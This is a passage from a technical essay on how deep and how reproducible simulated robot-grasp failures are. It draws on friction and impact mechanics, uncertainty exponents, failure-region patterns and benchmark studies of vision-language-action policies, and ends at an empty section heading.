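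The bound can also be far above the actual mean depth. In the toy grasp, the 0.4 mm strip where the finger catches the jar's rim accounts for 4.1% of grasps. A region with that probability could have a mean depth of up to 1.2 mm, but the strip's is 0.1 mm, because a narrow strip where grasps are likely can have the same probability as a wide region where they are unlikely.

### Nominal spread and reset error

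The bound does not show that rare failures are brittle, because it measures depth relative to how much a scene varies in ordinary use. Whether a failure recurs on hardware depends on how accurately someone can recreate the scene. If the jar's position has a standard deviation of 30 mm in ordinary use, a mean depth of 0.28 standard deviations is about 8 mm, and a careful experimenter can place a jar much more accurately than that.

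To see how many failures would flip, suppose that depth follows an exponential distribution with mean m. This is roughly what a flat boundary gives when failures are rare. Suppose also that the reset error across the boundary is normal with standard deviation s and no bias. A failure of depth d flips with probability Φ(−d/s), by the recurrence formula. Averaging this over all depths gives

flip probability = 1/2 − exp(r²/2)Φ(−r), with r = s/m.

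With a mean depth of 8 mm, a reset error of 2 mm (r = 0.25) flips about 9% of failures. An error of 8 mm (r = 1) flips 24%, and one of 32 mm (r = 4) flips 41%. At 32 mm, the experimenter places the jar no more accurately than people do in ordinary use, and most of the failures still recur.

A bias in the resets can bring the flip probability above 50%, which no value of r can do. If every reset puts the jar 8 mm too far towards success, with no random error, every failure shallower than 8 mm flips. Under the same exponential distribution, that is 63% of failures.

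The answer also depends on which parameter takes the scene across the boundary. Suppose friction has a standard deviation of 0.1 in ordinary use, so that a mean depth of 0.28 standard deviations is 0.028. If nobody has measured the friction of the jar on the table, it may differ from the simulated value by about 0.1. Then r is about 3.6 and the flip probability is about 40%. The same laboratory could therefore reproduce nine in ten of its position failures but only six in ten of its friction failures, even though both have the same standardized depth.

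### When variation is not Gaussian

Many simulated tests draw each parameter uniformly from a range. A search for the most likely failure then no longer favours the boundary, but the limit on mean depth still applies. Applying Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, to a standard normal variable and rescaling the result to the range produces a uniform parameter. A change of one standard deviation in the normal variable then changes the parameter by at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, of its range. If each parameter is measured in units of its own range, the mean depth is therefore at most 0.40 times the Gaussian limit. For p = 0.001, this gives a limit of about 0.11, or 11 mm if each parameter spans 100 mm.

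That maximum allows for failure regions in many dimensions. If only one parameter matters, with a range of 100 mm, and the policy fails at one end of that range, then at a failure probability of 0.001 the failure region is 0.1 mm wide and has a mean depth of 0.05 mm. Such failures would be very brittle on almost any table.

Heavy tails weaken the argument. If a variable is exponentially distributed and failure occurs beyond some threshold, the mean depth of failures past that threshold is one standard deviation, however rare they are. With a Pareto tail, where the probability of exceeding x falls as a power of x, rarer failures are deeper. The tail in Breitung's example falls roughly as x to the power −6.7. If failure starts at x = 7, its probability is about 2 in a million and its mean depth is about 1.2, compared with 0.20 for an equally rare failure of a normal variable.

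Engineers often convert such variables to normal ones before they start, as Zuev describes. The bound then holds in the converted units, but a small distance there can be a long way in millimetres. Broccardo and Royset make a related point about structures. They compare two load distributions that give a structure the same failure probability, 2.45 in 10,000, but have differently shaped tails. Equal failure probabilities can then conceal different average overloads at failure. (Overload is a failure margin rather than a depth, but when load is the only thing that varies, the two coincide.)

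A rare but distinct condition can break the pattern. Suppose the jar usually stands in one place, with a spread of 30 mm, but once in 1,000 runs someone leaves it near a second place 300 mm away. If the policy fails everywhere more than halfway to the second place, nearly all its failures lie about 150 mm past the boundary. For a Gaussian with the same overall spread and failure probability, the mean distance past the boundary would be at most 9 mm. A missing light or an unfamiliar type of jar could produce rare failures of the same kind, and ordinary reset errors would not turn them into successes. Before applying the bound, an engineer should therefore check whether rare failures come from the far end of everyday variation or from a separate cause.

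### Failures in many dimensions

Structural engineers who work with long random inputs, such as earthquake records, raise a different objection. Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, question whether the design point, the most likely failure in standardized units, means much in strongly nonlinear problems. Beck and Zuev say that the classical methods built around the design point are inapplicable to such inputs. Alibrandi, Alani and Koh (2015), in *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis*, show that random samples in many dimensions lie in a thin shell far from the origin, but say the flat-boundary method may still work well in many engineering problems. Its weakness, in their view, is that it gives no indication of its own accuracy.

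Most failures can lie far from the design point without lying deep past the boundary. In the earlier example, a run fails when the sum of its 50 disturbances exceeds about 21. A typical random failure there looks like ordinary noise with a slight lean in one direction. It lies about 7 standard deviations from the design point, which is the most likely failure and has 50 equal disturbances. Almost all of that distance runs parallel to the boundary, and the mean depth is only 0.28 standard deviations, the same as it would be with one disturbance.

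Failures can lie even closer to a strongly curved boundary than to a flat one. Suppose the run fails instead when the overall size of the 50 disturbances, the square root of the sum of their squares, exceeds 9.3. This also happens about once in 1,000 runs. Every point on this boundary is equally likely, so there is no single design point, and the mean depth of failures is about 0.21. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat one most likely failure as representative, but it is no reason to expect deeper failures, because the isoperimetric bound does not depend on the number of dimensions.

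Over a long run, a small constant difference between the simulator and the hardware can eliminate many failures that would persist under much larger random noise. In the example with the sum, the average failure exceeds the limit by about 2, so reducing every nudge by 0.04 would prevent it. A motor that always pushes slightly less than its simulated counterpart can have this effect, because its error adds up over the run. Independent errors mostly cancel, so they would need a standard deviation of about 0.28 at each step, seven times as large, for their sum to have a standard deviation of 2.

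### The same inequality in image classification

Researchers had earlier used this geometry to explain adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier gets wrong after a change too small for a person to notice. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested whether these errors follow from a small error rate in a space with many dimensions. A common view was that they came instead from a flaw in the networks or their training.

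Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. It made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. But when they searched for errors on the inner sphere, they found them on average only 0.18 from random points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. They also proved that, for any model, the error rate limits the average distance to the nearest error, and several networks came close to that limit.

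Ford and colleagues extended the argument to real images with added Gaussian noise. Their formula for the distance from a clean image to the nearest error assumes a flat boundary, but it also gives an upper limit on the median distance from a noisy image, for any classifier. The five models they tested were close to this limit. They widened the set of errors to find how near an ordinary image is to an error, whereas the depth bound comes from widening the set of successes to find how near a failure is to a success.

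One of their plots shows a slice through a clean image and two errors that they found by adding random noise. Both errors lie very close to the classifier's boundary. At the noise level they used, 1.7% of noisy images were errors, so by the bound, the mean depth of an error is at most 0.018, while the noise moves an image of that size by about 2.8. Two errors in one slice are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the bound, which implies that most random errors should lie close to the boundary.

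The two results carry over to robots differently. Gilmer and colleagues' search found no errors when they trained the same kind of network on data with fewer than 100 dimensions, and a robot scene may have only eight parameters, as Kim's scenes do. With eight standardized Gaussian parameters, a typical scene lies about 2.8 standard deviations from the nominal one. If the policy fails once in 1,000 runs and the boundary is flat, half of all scenes are more than 3.09 standard deviations from the nearest failure. Most failures are then still close to a success, even though most successes are far from any failure.

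## How contact, friction and timing make outcomes flip

Failures can lie close to the boundary because of the search objective, or because scenes far past it are too rare to appear. Both explanations would apply even to a robot that never touched anything. Contact adds a third, because a small difference in force, position or timing can change the outcome of the same motion. This creates boundaries in places where the task otherwise succeeds, such as the strip in the toy grasp where a finger catches the rim.

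### Friction, edges and falls

Under Coulomb's law, the standard simple model of dry friction, two surfaces stick as long as the sideways force is at most the friction coefficient μ times the force pressing them together, and slide beyond that. *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data* (Ma and Rodriguez, 2018) plots the ratio of sideways force to pressing force for a rod pushing a steel block. The ratio stayed between −0.15 and 0.15 while the rod stuck to the block, and was at one of those limits while the rod slid.

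Suppose two fingers each press on a one-kilogram jar with a force of 10 newtons. Together they can hold up 20μ newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction, and the jar weighs 9.8 newtons, so the grip holds if μ is at least 0.49. If μ is 0.48, the jar accelerates downwards at only 0.2 metres per second squared, but after a second it has slipped 10 cm and left the fingers. Raising the coefficient by 0.01 would have prevented the drop. Slipping does not always change the outcome. If the robot holds the jar for only a tenth of a second before setting it down, the jar slips just a millimetre.

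At an edge, the direction of the contact force changes abruptly. A finger that comes down just outside a jar's rim slides along the jar's side, but a fraction of a millimetre further in, it lands on top of the rim and may tip the jar over. Inserting a peg into a hole is also sensitive to small position errors. A peg 0.5 mm narrower than its hole has 0.25 mm to spare on each side when centred. If a robot lowers it straight down with a position error of 1 mm (one standard deviation) in each horizontal direction, the peg goes in about 4% of the time. This rises to 47% with 2 mm of total clearance and practically 100% with 10 mm.

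Timing matters most when an error grows while the robot waits. *Formation Mechanism of a Basin of Attraction for Passive Dynamic Walking* (Obayashi, Aoi and colleagues, 2014) models a standing leg as an upside-down pendulum. Near upright, one component of its tilt grows by a factor of e every √(l/g) seconds, where l is the leg's length and g is gravitational acceleration. For a one-metre leg, this is 0.32 seconds. Suppose a robot normally starts a recovery step at a tilt of 9° and can still catch itself if it starts by 10°. It has 0.32 × ln(10/9) seconds to spare, or about 34 milliseconds, so it recovers if the command is 30 milliseconds late but falls if the command is 40 milliseconds late.

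### Thousands of identical pushes

Outcomes vary even in one of the simplest contact tasks, pushing a block across a table. Bauza and Rodriguez (2017), in *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing*, had an industrial robot make more than 300 different one-centimetre pushes, 100 times each. The sensors detected no differences between repeats of the same push. For some pushes the block ended up in nearly the same place every time, for others the paths spread out, and for a few they split into separate groups. The spread was between 10% and 40% of the motion, and varied up to tenfold between pushes. The same kinds of push were unreliable on different surfaces, so a policy could avoid some of this variation by choosing where and at what angle to push.

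Ma and Rodriguez then asked how much of the variation is random. They analysed 2,000 repeats of a 150 mm push on each of four surfaces. After every push, the robot dragged the block back to roughly the middle, without restoring its orientation, and pushed it again from the same side of the block. The block's starting orientation strongly affected the result, which would not happen if friction were equal in all directions. The table gives the spread along the axis where it was larger, before and after they accounted for starting orientation with a fitted curve.

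| Surface | Standard deviation | Remaining error | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyurethane | 11.4 mm | 1.6 mm | 98% |
| Plywood | 8.6 mm | 3.4 mm | 84% |
| Delrin (a hard plastic) | 3.2 mm | 1.6 mm | 75% |
| ABS (a common plastic) | 5.3 mm | 3.2 mm | 63% |

The curves explained less of the block's rotation, and the error on Delrin stayed at 1.3°. Ma and Rodriguez attribute the remaining error to uneven surfaces and wear. On ABS and Delrin, the block kept returning to much the same orientation, so the robot wore down the same patch over hundreds of pushes.

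On plywood, the fitted friction coefficient is about 0.29 in one direction and 0.22 in the opposite one. In simulations of the pushes with equal friction in all directions, all 500 paths fell on a single line. With direction-dependent friction, the simulated paths fanned out much as the real ones had.

If a simulator leaves out the grain of the table, the kind of error therefore depends on the test. If every push goes the same way across the table, the grain shifts every run equally. This adds to the bias b in the recurrence formula, and a simulated failure may recur almost always or almost never. If the direction varies, the grain adds to the spread s instead. Suppose a simulated push on polyurethane leaves the block 5 mm outside its target, the simulator gets the average right, and the spread is roughly normal. The failure then recurs about 67% of the time when nobody controls the starting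 orientation, and more than 99% of the time when the simulator accounts for orientation.

### When two contacts land together

The order of two contacts can matter more than the strength of either. Halm and Posa (2021), in *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous Frictional Impact*, give the example of a phone that falls flat, so that two corners hit the ground almost together. If the left corner hits first and sticks, the phone rotates until the right corner hits, then pivots about the right corner while the left lifts off. If the right corner hits first, the opposite happens. If both hit at exactly the same moment, the phone may come to rest.

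A 15 cm phone dropped from 5 cm lands at about 1 metre per second. If it is tilted by 0.1°, one corner is 0.26 mm lower than the other and lands a quarter of a millisecond earlier. No laboratory sets a phone's tilt that precisely by hand. In a simulator with 4-millisecond steps, the phone falls 4 mm per step, so both corners can land in the same step at any tilt below about 1.5°.

The simulator then needs a rule for choosing an outcome, such as symmetry or the greatest loss of energy. A symmetric rule leaves the phone at rest. A failure that depends on this outcome resembles the strip in the toy grasp, since a slight tilt either way can prevent it. On hardware, the failure could recur far less than half the time. Real corners deform, so two impacts can overlap slightly, which gives the strip some width. Halm and Posa warn that a policy trained in such a simulator may also learn to rely on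 an outcome that does not occur reliably in the real world.

Robots often make several impacts at nearly the same time, and the outcome can depend on their order. *Modeling and Analysis of Non-unique Behaviors in Multiple Frictional Impacts* (Halm and Posa, 2019) describes a simple walking machine that lands on two feet. Common simulators bring it to rest, but if the feet land one after the other, one of them can lift off again. The paper also describes a box that slides along the floor into a wall, where the order of the impacts affects whether the box leaves the floor and how fast.

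The model, which treats bodies as perfectly rigid and impacts as instantaneous, can produce several outcomes from one initial state, but a real phone does one thing each time. Halm and Posa take the model's multiple outcomes as a sign that the real outcome is extremely sensitive to the initial state. The number of outcomes also depends on the model's assumptions. In *A propagative model of simultaneous impact*, Seghete and Murphey (2017) find a single outcome when they assume that bodies do not bounce and resolve all the contacts together. For bouncing bodies, they generally find several outcomes, but only finitely many. Halm and Posa allow impacts to happen in any order and include friction, and they find several outcomes even without bouncing.

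A smaller time step does not necessarily make a simulated collision more accurate. Seghete and Murphey simulated three balls in a row with Bullet, a popular physics engine, and found that a collision meant to conserve energy could increase it by up to 30%. The error stayed the same when they raised the rate from 60 to 6,000 steps per second. They had more success when they adjusted the proportions and gait of a simulated two-legged robot with a tail until its simultaneous impacts had only one possible outcome.

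### The uncertainty exponent

A sharp boundary can still have a simple shape. For the phone, the boundary is roughly the set of scenes with zero tilt, so halving the error in tilt halves the share of drops in which the order of impacts is uncertain. Other boundaries are so intricate that halving the error barely reduces the share of uncertain outcomes.

The *uncertainty exponent* α measures this. Let f(ε) be the share of scenes whose outcome a perturbation of size ε can flip. For small ε,

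f(ε) ≈ Cε^α,

where C is a constant. To estimate α, an engineer can draw scenes at random, move each by ε in a random direction, count the changed outcomes, and repeat with smaller values of ε. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the slope is α. Daza, Wagemakers and colleagues (2016), in *Basin entropy*, credit the measure to Grebogi and colleagues, who showed that α equals the number of parameters minus the dimension of the boundary. With two parameters, a smooth boundary is a curve of dimension 1, so α = 1. A fractal curve, which has detail at every scale, can have a dimension anywhere between 1 and 2, so α is lower.

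Halving the flips requires dividing the error by 2^(1/α). With α = 1, an engineer has to reset the scene twice as accurately. With α = 0.2, the resets must be 32 times as accurate, so a 1 mm error would have to fall to 0.03 mm. *Basin Entropy and Shearless Barrier Breakup in Open Non-Twist Hamiltonian Systems* reports even lower exponents, 0.0066 and 0.0054, for a mathematical system unrelated to robots. With exponents that low, halving the flips would require an error more than 10⁴⁵ times smaller, so more accurate resets would be useless.

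The constant C also matters, because it grows with the size of the boundary. Suppose the offsets in the toy grasp are spread evenly between −10 and 10 mm. The boundary consists of four points: the two ends of the working range and the two edges of the rim strip. An error of up to 0.1 mm can flip the outcome of any scene within 0.1 mm of one of these points, which is 4% of all scenes. Without the strip, the boundary would have two points and the share would be 2%. Halving the error halves both figures, so α is 1 in either case. Daza and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of a particle that settles into one of two valleys. Less damping stretched the boundary and made the outcome harder to predict, but α stayed at 1.

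The exponent describes scenes drawn at random. It says little about a failure that an optimizer has pushed right up to the boundary.

### A walker with no controller

The simplest passive walker has an especially intricate boundary. It consists of two rigid legs joined at a frictionless hip, and it walks down a gentle slope without a motor or controller. Obayashi and colleagues describe the start of each step by the angle and angular speed of the standing leg just after a foot lands. The starts from which the walker keeps walking form a very thin, V-shaped region with fractal-like slits.

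They explain the shape one step at a time. The starts that lead to at least one completed step form a long, thin band. It is thin because errors grow quickly when the walker is near upright. With a one-metre leg, an error grows about 20-fold in a second, so the range of suitable starts is only about a twentieth as wide as the range the walker must end that second in. To take a second step, the walker must also finish the first one inside the band, which bends the region into a V. Requiring a third step cuts a slit into it, and by the eighth the region is a pattern of stripes.

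The shape hardly changed on steeper slopes, even where the gait became chaotic. It seems to come from the physics of balancing rather than from one particular gait. The shape also depends on how long the walker has to keep going. If the test ended after one step, the boundary would be much simpler, though the region of success would still be very thin.

### What feedback can correct

The walker is a poor guide to most robots because their policies measure and correct errors. If the one-metre leg's tilt is left uncorrected, it grows by about 5% every sixtieth of a second and is 23 times as large after a second. If a controller sends 60 commands a second and each removes a fifth of the tilt, the tilt instead shrinks by about 16% per cycle, and almost nothing is left after a second. The robot then recovers from a broad range of starting states, limited mainly by the strength of its motors, the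 delay in its commands and the accuracy of its sensors.

Feedback can help a robot tolerate errors even in assembly, where a small change can turn success into failure. In *Play2Perfect*, Lum, Kedia and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a five-fingered robot hand, first to move random objects to random poses in simulation and then to perform specific assembly tasks. During training, they added noise of 1 cm and 5° to the object poses given to the policy. In simulation, the finished policies tolerated more noise than that, although screwing a leg into a table was more sensitive to noise than the other tasks.

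On a real robot, the policy inserted a peg in 10 of 10 attempts with 10 mm of clearance, 9 of 10 with 2 mm, and 6 of 10 with 0.5 mm. It often approached at a tilt rather than lowering the peg straight down, touched down near the hole, made small corrections while in contact, and pushed once the peg was lined up. A version without the assembly training tended to head directly for the goal, and succeeded in 60%, 20% and 0% of attempts at the same clearances. The peg and holes were the same, so the policy's strategy must account for much of the difference in how sharply success depends on position.

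A policy can also learn a fragile strategy for a task that allows a robust one. When Lum and colleagues trained a policy from scratch on an easier version of the insertion, it learned to balance the peg on the thumb instead of gripping it. It succeeded almost every time until they applied outside forces in simulation. A force of 10 newtons cut its success rate to about 20%, while the policy that had practiced earlier stayed above 75% even under the largest forces they tried.

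Feedback works only if the robot's corrections have the expected effect. In the simulator, the part with the hole could not move, but in the real setup it was taped to a foam tabletop and sometimes shifted under contact. When it shifted, the policy's corrections no longer moved the peg relative to the hole as they had in training. Better placement of the peg would not have prevented these failures.

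Feedback also cannot remove an error in the sensor that guides it. If a camera on the robot's wrist is turned by 1°, an object 20 cm away appears 3.5 mm from its true position. A policy using this image may steer the gripper accurately to the wrong place. This would explain why π0.5, in the tests by Yang and colleagues, coped better with moved objects than with a moved wrist camera. Two related policies were also more sensitive to the wrist camera than to the external one. π0-FAST succeeded in 25% of runs with the wrist camera moved and 45% with the external camera moved, while π0 succeeded in 10% and 50%. Each figure comes from few runs, but the pattern is similar for all three policies. Large changes in lighting, by contrast, hardly affected π0.5.

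### Where to expect sharp or intricate boundaries

Sharp boundaries are most likely when the robot gets one chance and a contact decides the result, as when it closes its fingers near a rim or lowers a peg without searching for the hole. The position of the edge relative to the finger or peg is then critical, and so is friction if the grip has little force to spare. When a robot has to catch its balance, a timing difference of a few hundredths of a second can decide the outcome. Most of these boundaries should be smooth, with α close to 1, so reducing reset error should make unpredictable outcomes proportionally rarer.

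A boundary generally becomes intricate only when errors grow repeatedly and nothing corrects them. This is most likely after the robot has lost control, for example when a dropped jar tumbles and knocks into other objects. If the test counts a failure only when the jar ends up on the floor, the result depends on all those collisions. Counting a failure as soon as the jar leaves the gripper should give a much simpler boundary.

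The boundary should be less sensitive to a parameter when the policy can observe errors in it and has time to correct them. Object position is often such a parameter for a policy with a well-mounted wrist camera. Friction, command delay and wrist camera pose are harder to observe, so a search over them is more likely to find failures that a small physical deviation can undo. These are predictions from mechanics, since none of the exponents above was measured on a robot policy. An engineer could test them by perturbing one parameter at a time and comparing how quickly the flips disappear as the perturbations shrink.

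## Narrow and broad failure regions

Contact can create failure regions a fraction of a millimetre wide, but a policy can also fail over a large, connected range of scenes. If every training example has the jar on the left half of the table, the policy may fail all over the right half. It may also have learned a grip that works for upright jars but never for jars on their side. Small changes to the scene would not prevent either failure, so both should recur on a real robot even if the test setup is imprecise. On this rival view, learned policies fail mainly because of missing training data or a wrong strategy, and brittle failures are a minor part of the problem.

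### Block, strip and point patterns

*A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) describes three patterns that Chan and colleagues identified in how the inputs that break a software program are arranged. In a *block* pattern, the failing inputs fill one or a few compact regions. In a *strip* pattern, they form a long, narrow band. In a *point* pattern, they lie in tiny, isolated spots across the input range.

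The review gives a small example bug for each pattern. A program that uses the wrong formula whenever two inputs x and y both lie between 0 and 10 fails over a square block. A program that checks whether y is at most 0 instead of at most 1 fails in the strip between those two values. A program that goes wrong only when x and y are both multiples of 4 fails at scattered points.

The pattern of failures affects their depth even when the failure rate is the same. Suppose a jar can stand anywhere on a table one metre square, and the policy fails at 1% of positions. These positions lie away from the table's edges, except where a strip of them crosses an edge.

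| Pattern | Robot example | Shape covering 1% of the table | Mean depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Jar stands in an area missing from the training data | One square 10 cm wide | 17 mm |
| Strip | Finger catches the jar's rim | One band 1 cm wide | 2.5 mm |
| Point | Dropped jar tumbles into other objects | 100 squares 1 cm wide | 1.7 mm |

An experimenter who places the jar to within 2 mm would reproduce most of the block failures but could easily miss many of the others.

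Chan and colleagues thought that blocks and strips were probably more common than points. Several older studies in the review report that failing inputs cluster. Bishop, for example, found that the large majority of detected faults caused connected failure regions with sharp edges. In *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) conclude that a failing input's neighbours will most likely fail too, and use this to trace a failure region outwards from a single failure.

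This is evidence against scattered points, but the failures could still be brittle, because a narrow strip is also connected. The studies also concern bugs in hand-written programs, where a condition in the code often sets the boundary of the failure region. A neural network has no such condition in its code, so evidence from robot policies is needed to show that their failure regions are broad.

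### Missing data and wrong strategies

Some policies seem to have memorized their training scenes. Kim cites LIBERO-PRO, a version of the LIBERO benchmark that changes the objects, instructions, starting states or surroundings. Models that had succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original had success rates near zero on the modified version. Its developers attribute the drop to memorized action sequences and layouts. A policy that replays a memorized motion can succeed only near the layouts it was trained on, so its failure region covers nearly all other layouts.

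Other failures look like a wrong choice of action. In *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a robot that was supposed to open a cabinet's top drawer instead made a placing motion near a plate. *Failing Forward* (2026) sorts 424 failed episodes by root cause. Failed grasps were the largest group, but the robot attempted no action in 96 episodes (22.6%) and went for the wrong object in 22 (5.2%). Moving the right object by a millimetre would presumably not have prevented many of the failures in these last two groups.

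A wrong strategy does not always produce a deep failure, however. In another case from *LIBERO-RECOVER*, the robot failed to grasp a bowl and then carried its empty gripper to the plate. The policy apparently does not check whether the robot is holding anything, so it might make the same mistake after any missed grasp. But if the gripper missed the bowl by only a millimetre, the failure is shallow, because moving the bowl by a millimetre would have made the run succeed.

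In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) ran four policies in 320 trials on a cheap real arm. They distinguished execution problems, such as unstable grasps and repetitive motions, from cases where the policy acted on a wrong idea of the scene, and found that execution problems dominated. The arm has loose joints and imprecise motors, so it would probably make such errors even with a better policy. These categories also don't show whether the failure regions were narrow or broad, since a policy can lose its grip in the same way from every starting position.

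### Do failing scenes have failing neighbours?

Finding out whether failures fill connected areas requires testing neighbouring scenes and recording their positions. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models*, An, He and colleagues (2026) did this by moving an object unrelated to the task around a 14 × 14 grid, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. Each grid cell was about as wide as the object. The five policies tested failed in 15% to 58% of runs, depending on the policy and the benchmark.

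Moran's I measures clustering. It is near 0 when high and low values are scattered at random and approaches 1 when neighbouring cells are very similar. On LIBERO it ranged from 0.49 to 0.86. The risky areas were in different places for different policies, so task geometry alone does not explain them.

A cluster several cells wide is several object-widths across, much larger than a careful experimenter's reset error. This is good evidence that risk varies over broad areas within ordinary scenes. It is weaker evidence about the depth of any one failure. If the policy fails in half the runs in a cell, it may fail half the time at every position, or always fail at half the positions, in strips too thin for the grid to resolve.

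In *Mulligan*, a study of where to collect new training data, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) also found that failures were concentrated in a minority of starting states. In one simulated task, a robot arm fits a square nut over a peg. They ran one policy 50 times from each of 80 fixed starting states, which combined a 2 × 5 grid of nut positions with eight rotations. The policy succeeded in 86% of runs overall, and at or near 100% in most states. The hardest 20 states accounted for 94.8% of the failures, which works out to a failure rate of about 53% in those states and 1% in the other 60.

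The policy's 300 training episodes started from states spread evenly over the whole range, so a shortage of episodes in the hard areas does not explain this pattern. The hard states may need more examples than the easy ones, or more precise movements.

The results do not show whether the 20 hard states are next to each other, because the published plot orders the states by success rate instead of position. Even a map would leave large gaps, since the rotations are 45° apart and the five positions about 3 cm apart. The policy could succeed somewhere between two neighbouring states where it fails. The policy is also stochastic, so a state where it fails 53% of the time is close to the boundary by Kim's 50% convention, however many centimetres it is from an easy state.

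The hard states seem to lie together. Ankile and colleagues summarized where failures occurred in this task with a simple score based on the nut's position and rotation, and used that score to choose later training scenes. In a real version of the task, the hardest starts have the nut close to the robot's base with its handle pointing towards the robot. From these starts, a human operator has to turn the nut with one finger of the gripper before grasping it. A policy that has not learned this extra step could fail over a wide range of angles. In a cable-routing task, success fell from 17.6% for the straightest cable paths to 2.5% for those with the sharpest bends. Connected failure regions are plausible in these tasks, but nobody has mapped the failures finely enough to be sure.

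### A search that gives no credit for certain failure

Even if broad failure regions are common, a search can return mostly borderline scenes because of how it scores them. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents such a search, Q-DEG. It varies 25 scene parameters: the positions of objects, the camera's position and angle, the light's position, and the colours of the background and reflections. If a proposed scene contradicts the instruction, for example by moving a bowl away from the plate it should be next to, the program makes the smallest correction that makes the scene match the instruction again.

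Q-DEG runs the policy four times in each scene and scores the scene by the share of runs that fail, except that a scene where all four fail gets zero. It gets zero because Zhao and colleagues want to retrain the policy on its own successes in difficult scenes, and a scene without a success provides no data for that. They say they are looking for scenes "near the boundary of the base VLA's capabilities" (a VLA is a policy that takes images and a written instruction as input).

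The effect of this rule is easy to calculate. If a scene's true failure rate is p, the average share of failed runs is p, and the rule removes the cases where all four fail, which have probability p⁴. The average score is therefore

p − p⁴,

which is highest at a failure rate of about 63%. A scene that fails 95% of the time scores 0.14 on average, slightly less than one that fails 15% of the time.

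Q-DEG also rewards variety. It sorts scenes into a grid according to the policy's internal activations at the start of a run and gives a scene more credit if the search has found few difficult scenes in the same cell. The evolutionary optimizer CMA-ES proposes the new scenes.

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with a plain CMA-ES search that maximized the failure rate without rewarding variety, and with random scenes close to the default one. Each method had 3,200 runs, enough for 800 scenes. For two of the three policies, plain CMA-ES found about as many scenes with mixed outcomes as Q-DEG, but its scenes clustered around a few configurations. For π0.5, the most robust of the three, Q-DEG found more mixed-outcome scenes than plain CMA-ES.

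The scenes it found were borderline. On a set held back from training, the original policies succeeded 55%, 47% and 38% of the time, compared with 96% to 98% in the default scenes.

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues drew scenes uniformly from the whole valid range of each parameter. Out of 800 scenes, the average number with mixed outcomes was 0 for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT (a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA) and 179 for π0.5. These numbers were low because the policies failed consistently in the unfamiliar scenes, and for π0-FAST practically the whole range was a failure region.

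Q-DEG therefore returned borderline scenes because its score selected them, not because most failures in that range were borderline. An engineer who saw only its output could easily assume, wrongly, that most were. A mixed outcome also doesn't prove that a scene is shallow, because a random policy may fail 60% of the time over a wide area. To tell these cases apart, an engineer needs to test nearby scenes.

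### Breadth depends on the range tested

The uniform test doesn't show that the policies would fail in most of the scenes they meet in use. With 25 parameters, a policy can tolerate wide variation in each one and still fail in almost all uniformly drawn scenes. Suppose it succeeds when every parameter is within the middle 80% of its range and fails otherwise. It would then succeed in only 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%, of uniformly drawn scenes.

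The failures in this example are also hard to undo. A typical scene has five parameters outside the tolerated range, and all five have to change before the policy succeeds. Changing a single parameter would be enough in only 2.4% of scenes, so a small reset error would rarely turn such a failure into a success.

Kim's results show how much wide parameter ranges affect the size of the failure region, even with eight parameters. Friction went down to 0.05, which is extremely slippery, and mass went up to 2 kg. For the scripted Franka controller, Kim classed only 0.35% of the parameter settings as safe, meaning a success rate of at least 70%. Removing the most slippery objects from the test would shrink the failure region without any change to the robot.

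A claim that a policy fails over a broad region should therefore state the range tested and how likely the scenes in it are. The study by An and colleagues found lower failure rates than the uniform test, but it is stronger evidence for broad failure regions in ordinary use. This is because a spare object can easily end up anywhere on a table, whereas 25 parameters rarely all take unusual values together.

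### Brittle failures are still real

In the toy grasp, the policy fails in a narrow rim strip from 2.0 to 2.4 mm and in a broad region beyond 6 mm. The same policy can therefore appear to have mostly brittle failures or mostly broad ones. The table shows how often each kind happens under different nominal variation.

| Offset in ordinary use | Failures in the strip | Failures beyond 6 mm | Strip's share of all failures |
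|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 2 mm | 4.4% of grasps | 0.27% | 94% |
| Normal, standard deviation 3 mm | 4.1% | 4.6% | 47% |
| Normal, standard deviation 4 mm | 3.4% | 13.4% | 20% |
| Uniform from −10 to 10 mm | 2.0% | 40% | 5% |

If people place the jar with a standard deviation of 2 mm, rim contacts cause nearly all the failures, but an engineer who tests uniformly over the whole range would conclude that these contacts hardly matter.

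Suppose the engineer simulates 10,000 grasps with this 2 mm spread. About 436 fail in the strip and 27 fail beyond 6 mm. The engineer then sets up each of these 463 failures once on a real table, with a reset error of 1 mm. About 16% of the strip failures recur. The broad failures recur more often, but still only about 69% of the time, because most of them lie just past 6 mm. About 87 of the 463 failures recur overall.

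In this example the simulator is exactly right, so the remaining failures are not simulator errors. The real robot will drop the jar in about 463 of every 10,000 ordinary grasps, while an engineer who ignored the strip would forecast only 27. Ordinary variation keeps bringing the gripper back into the strip, even though nobody can put it there on demand.

A brittle failure is therefore still a real failure. It can be almost useless as a demonstration, because the same scene may not fail again, yet matter a great deal to how often the robot fails. Removing the strip, for example, would prevent 94% of the dropped jars.

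The engineer can confirm that the strip is real by comparing failure rates at two aim points. The real grasp fails about 16% of the time when the engineer aims for 2.2 mm and about 1.5% of the time when the engineer aims for the centre. Fifty attempts at each would give about eight failures at 2.2 mm and one at the centre. If the rim contact existed only in the simulator, both rates would be close to zero.

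### Does training remove broad regions first?

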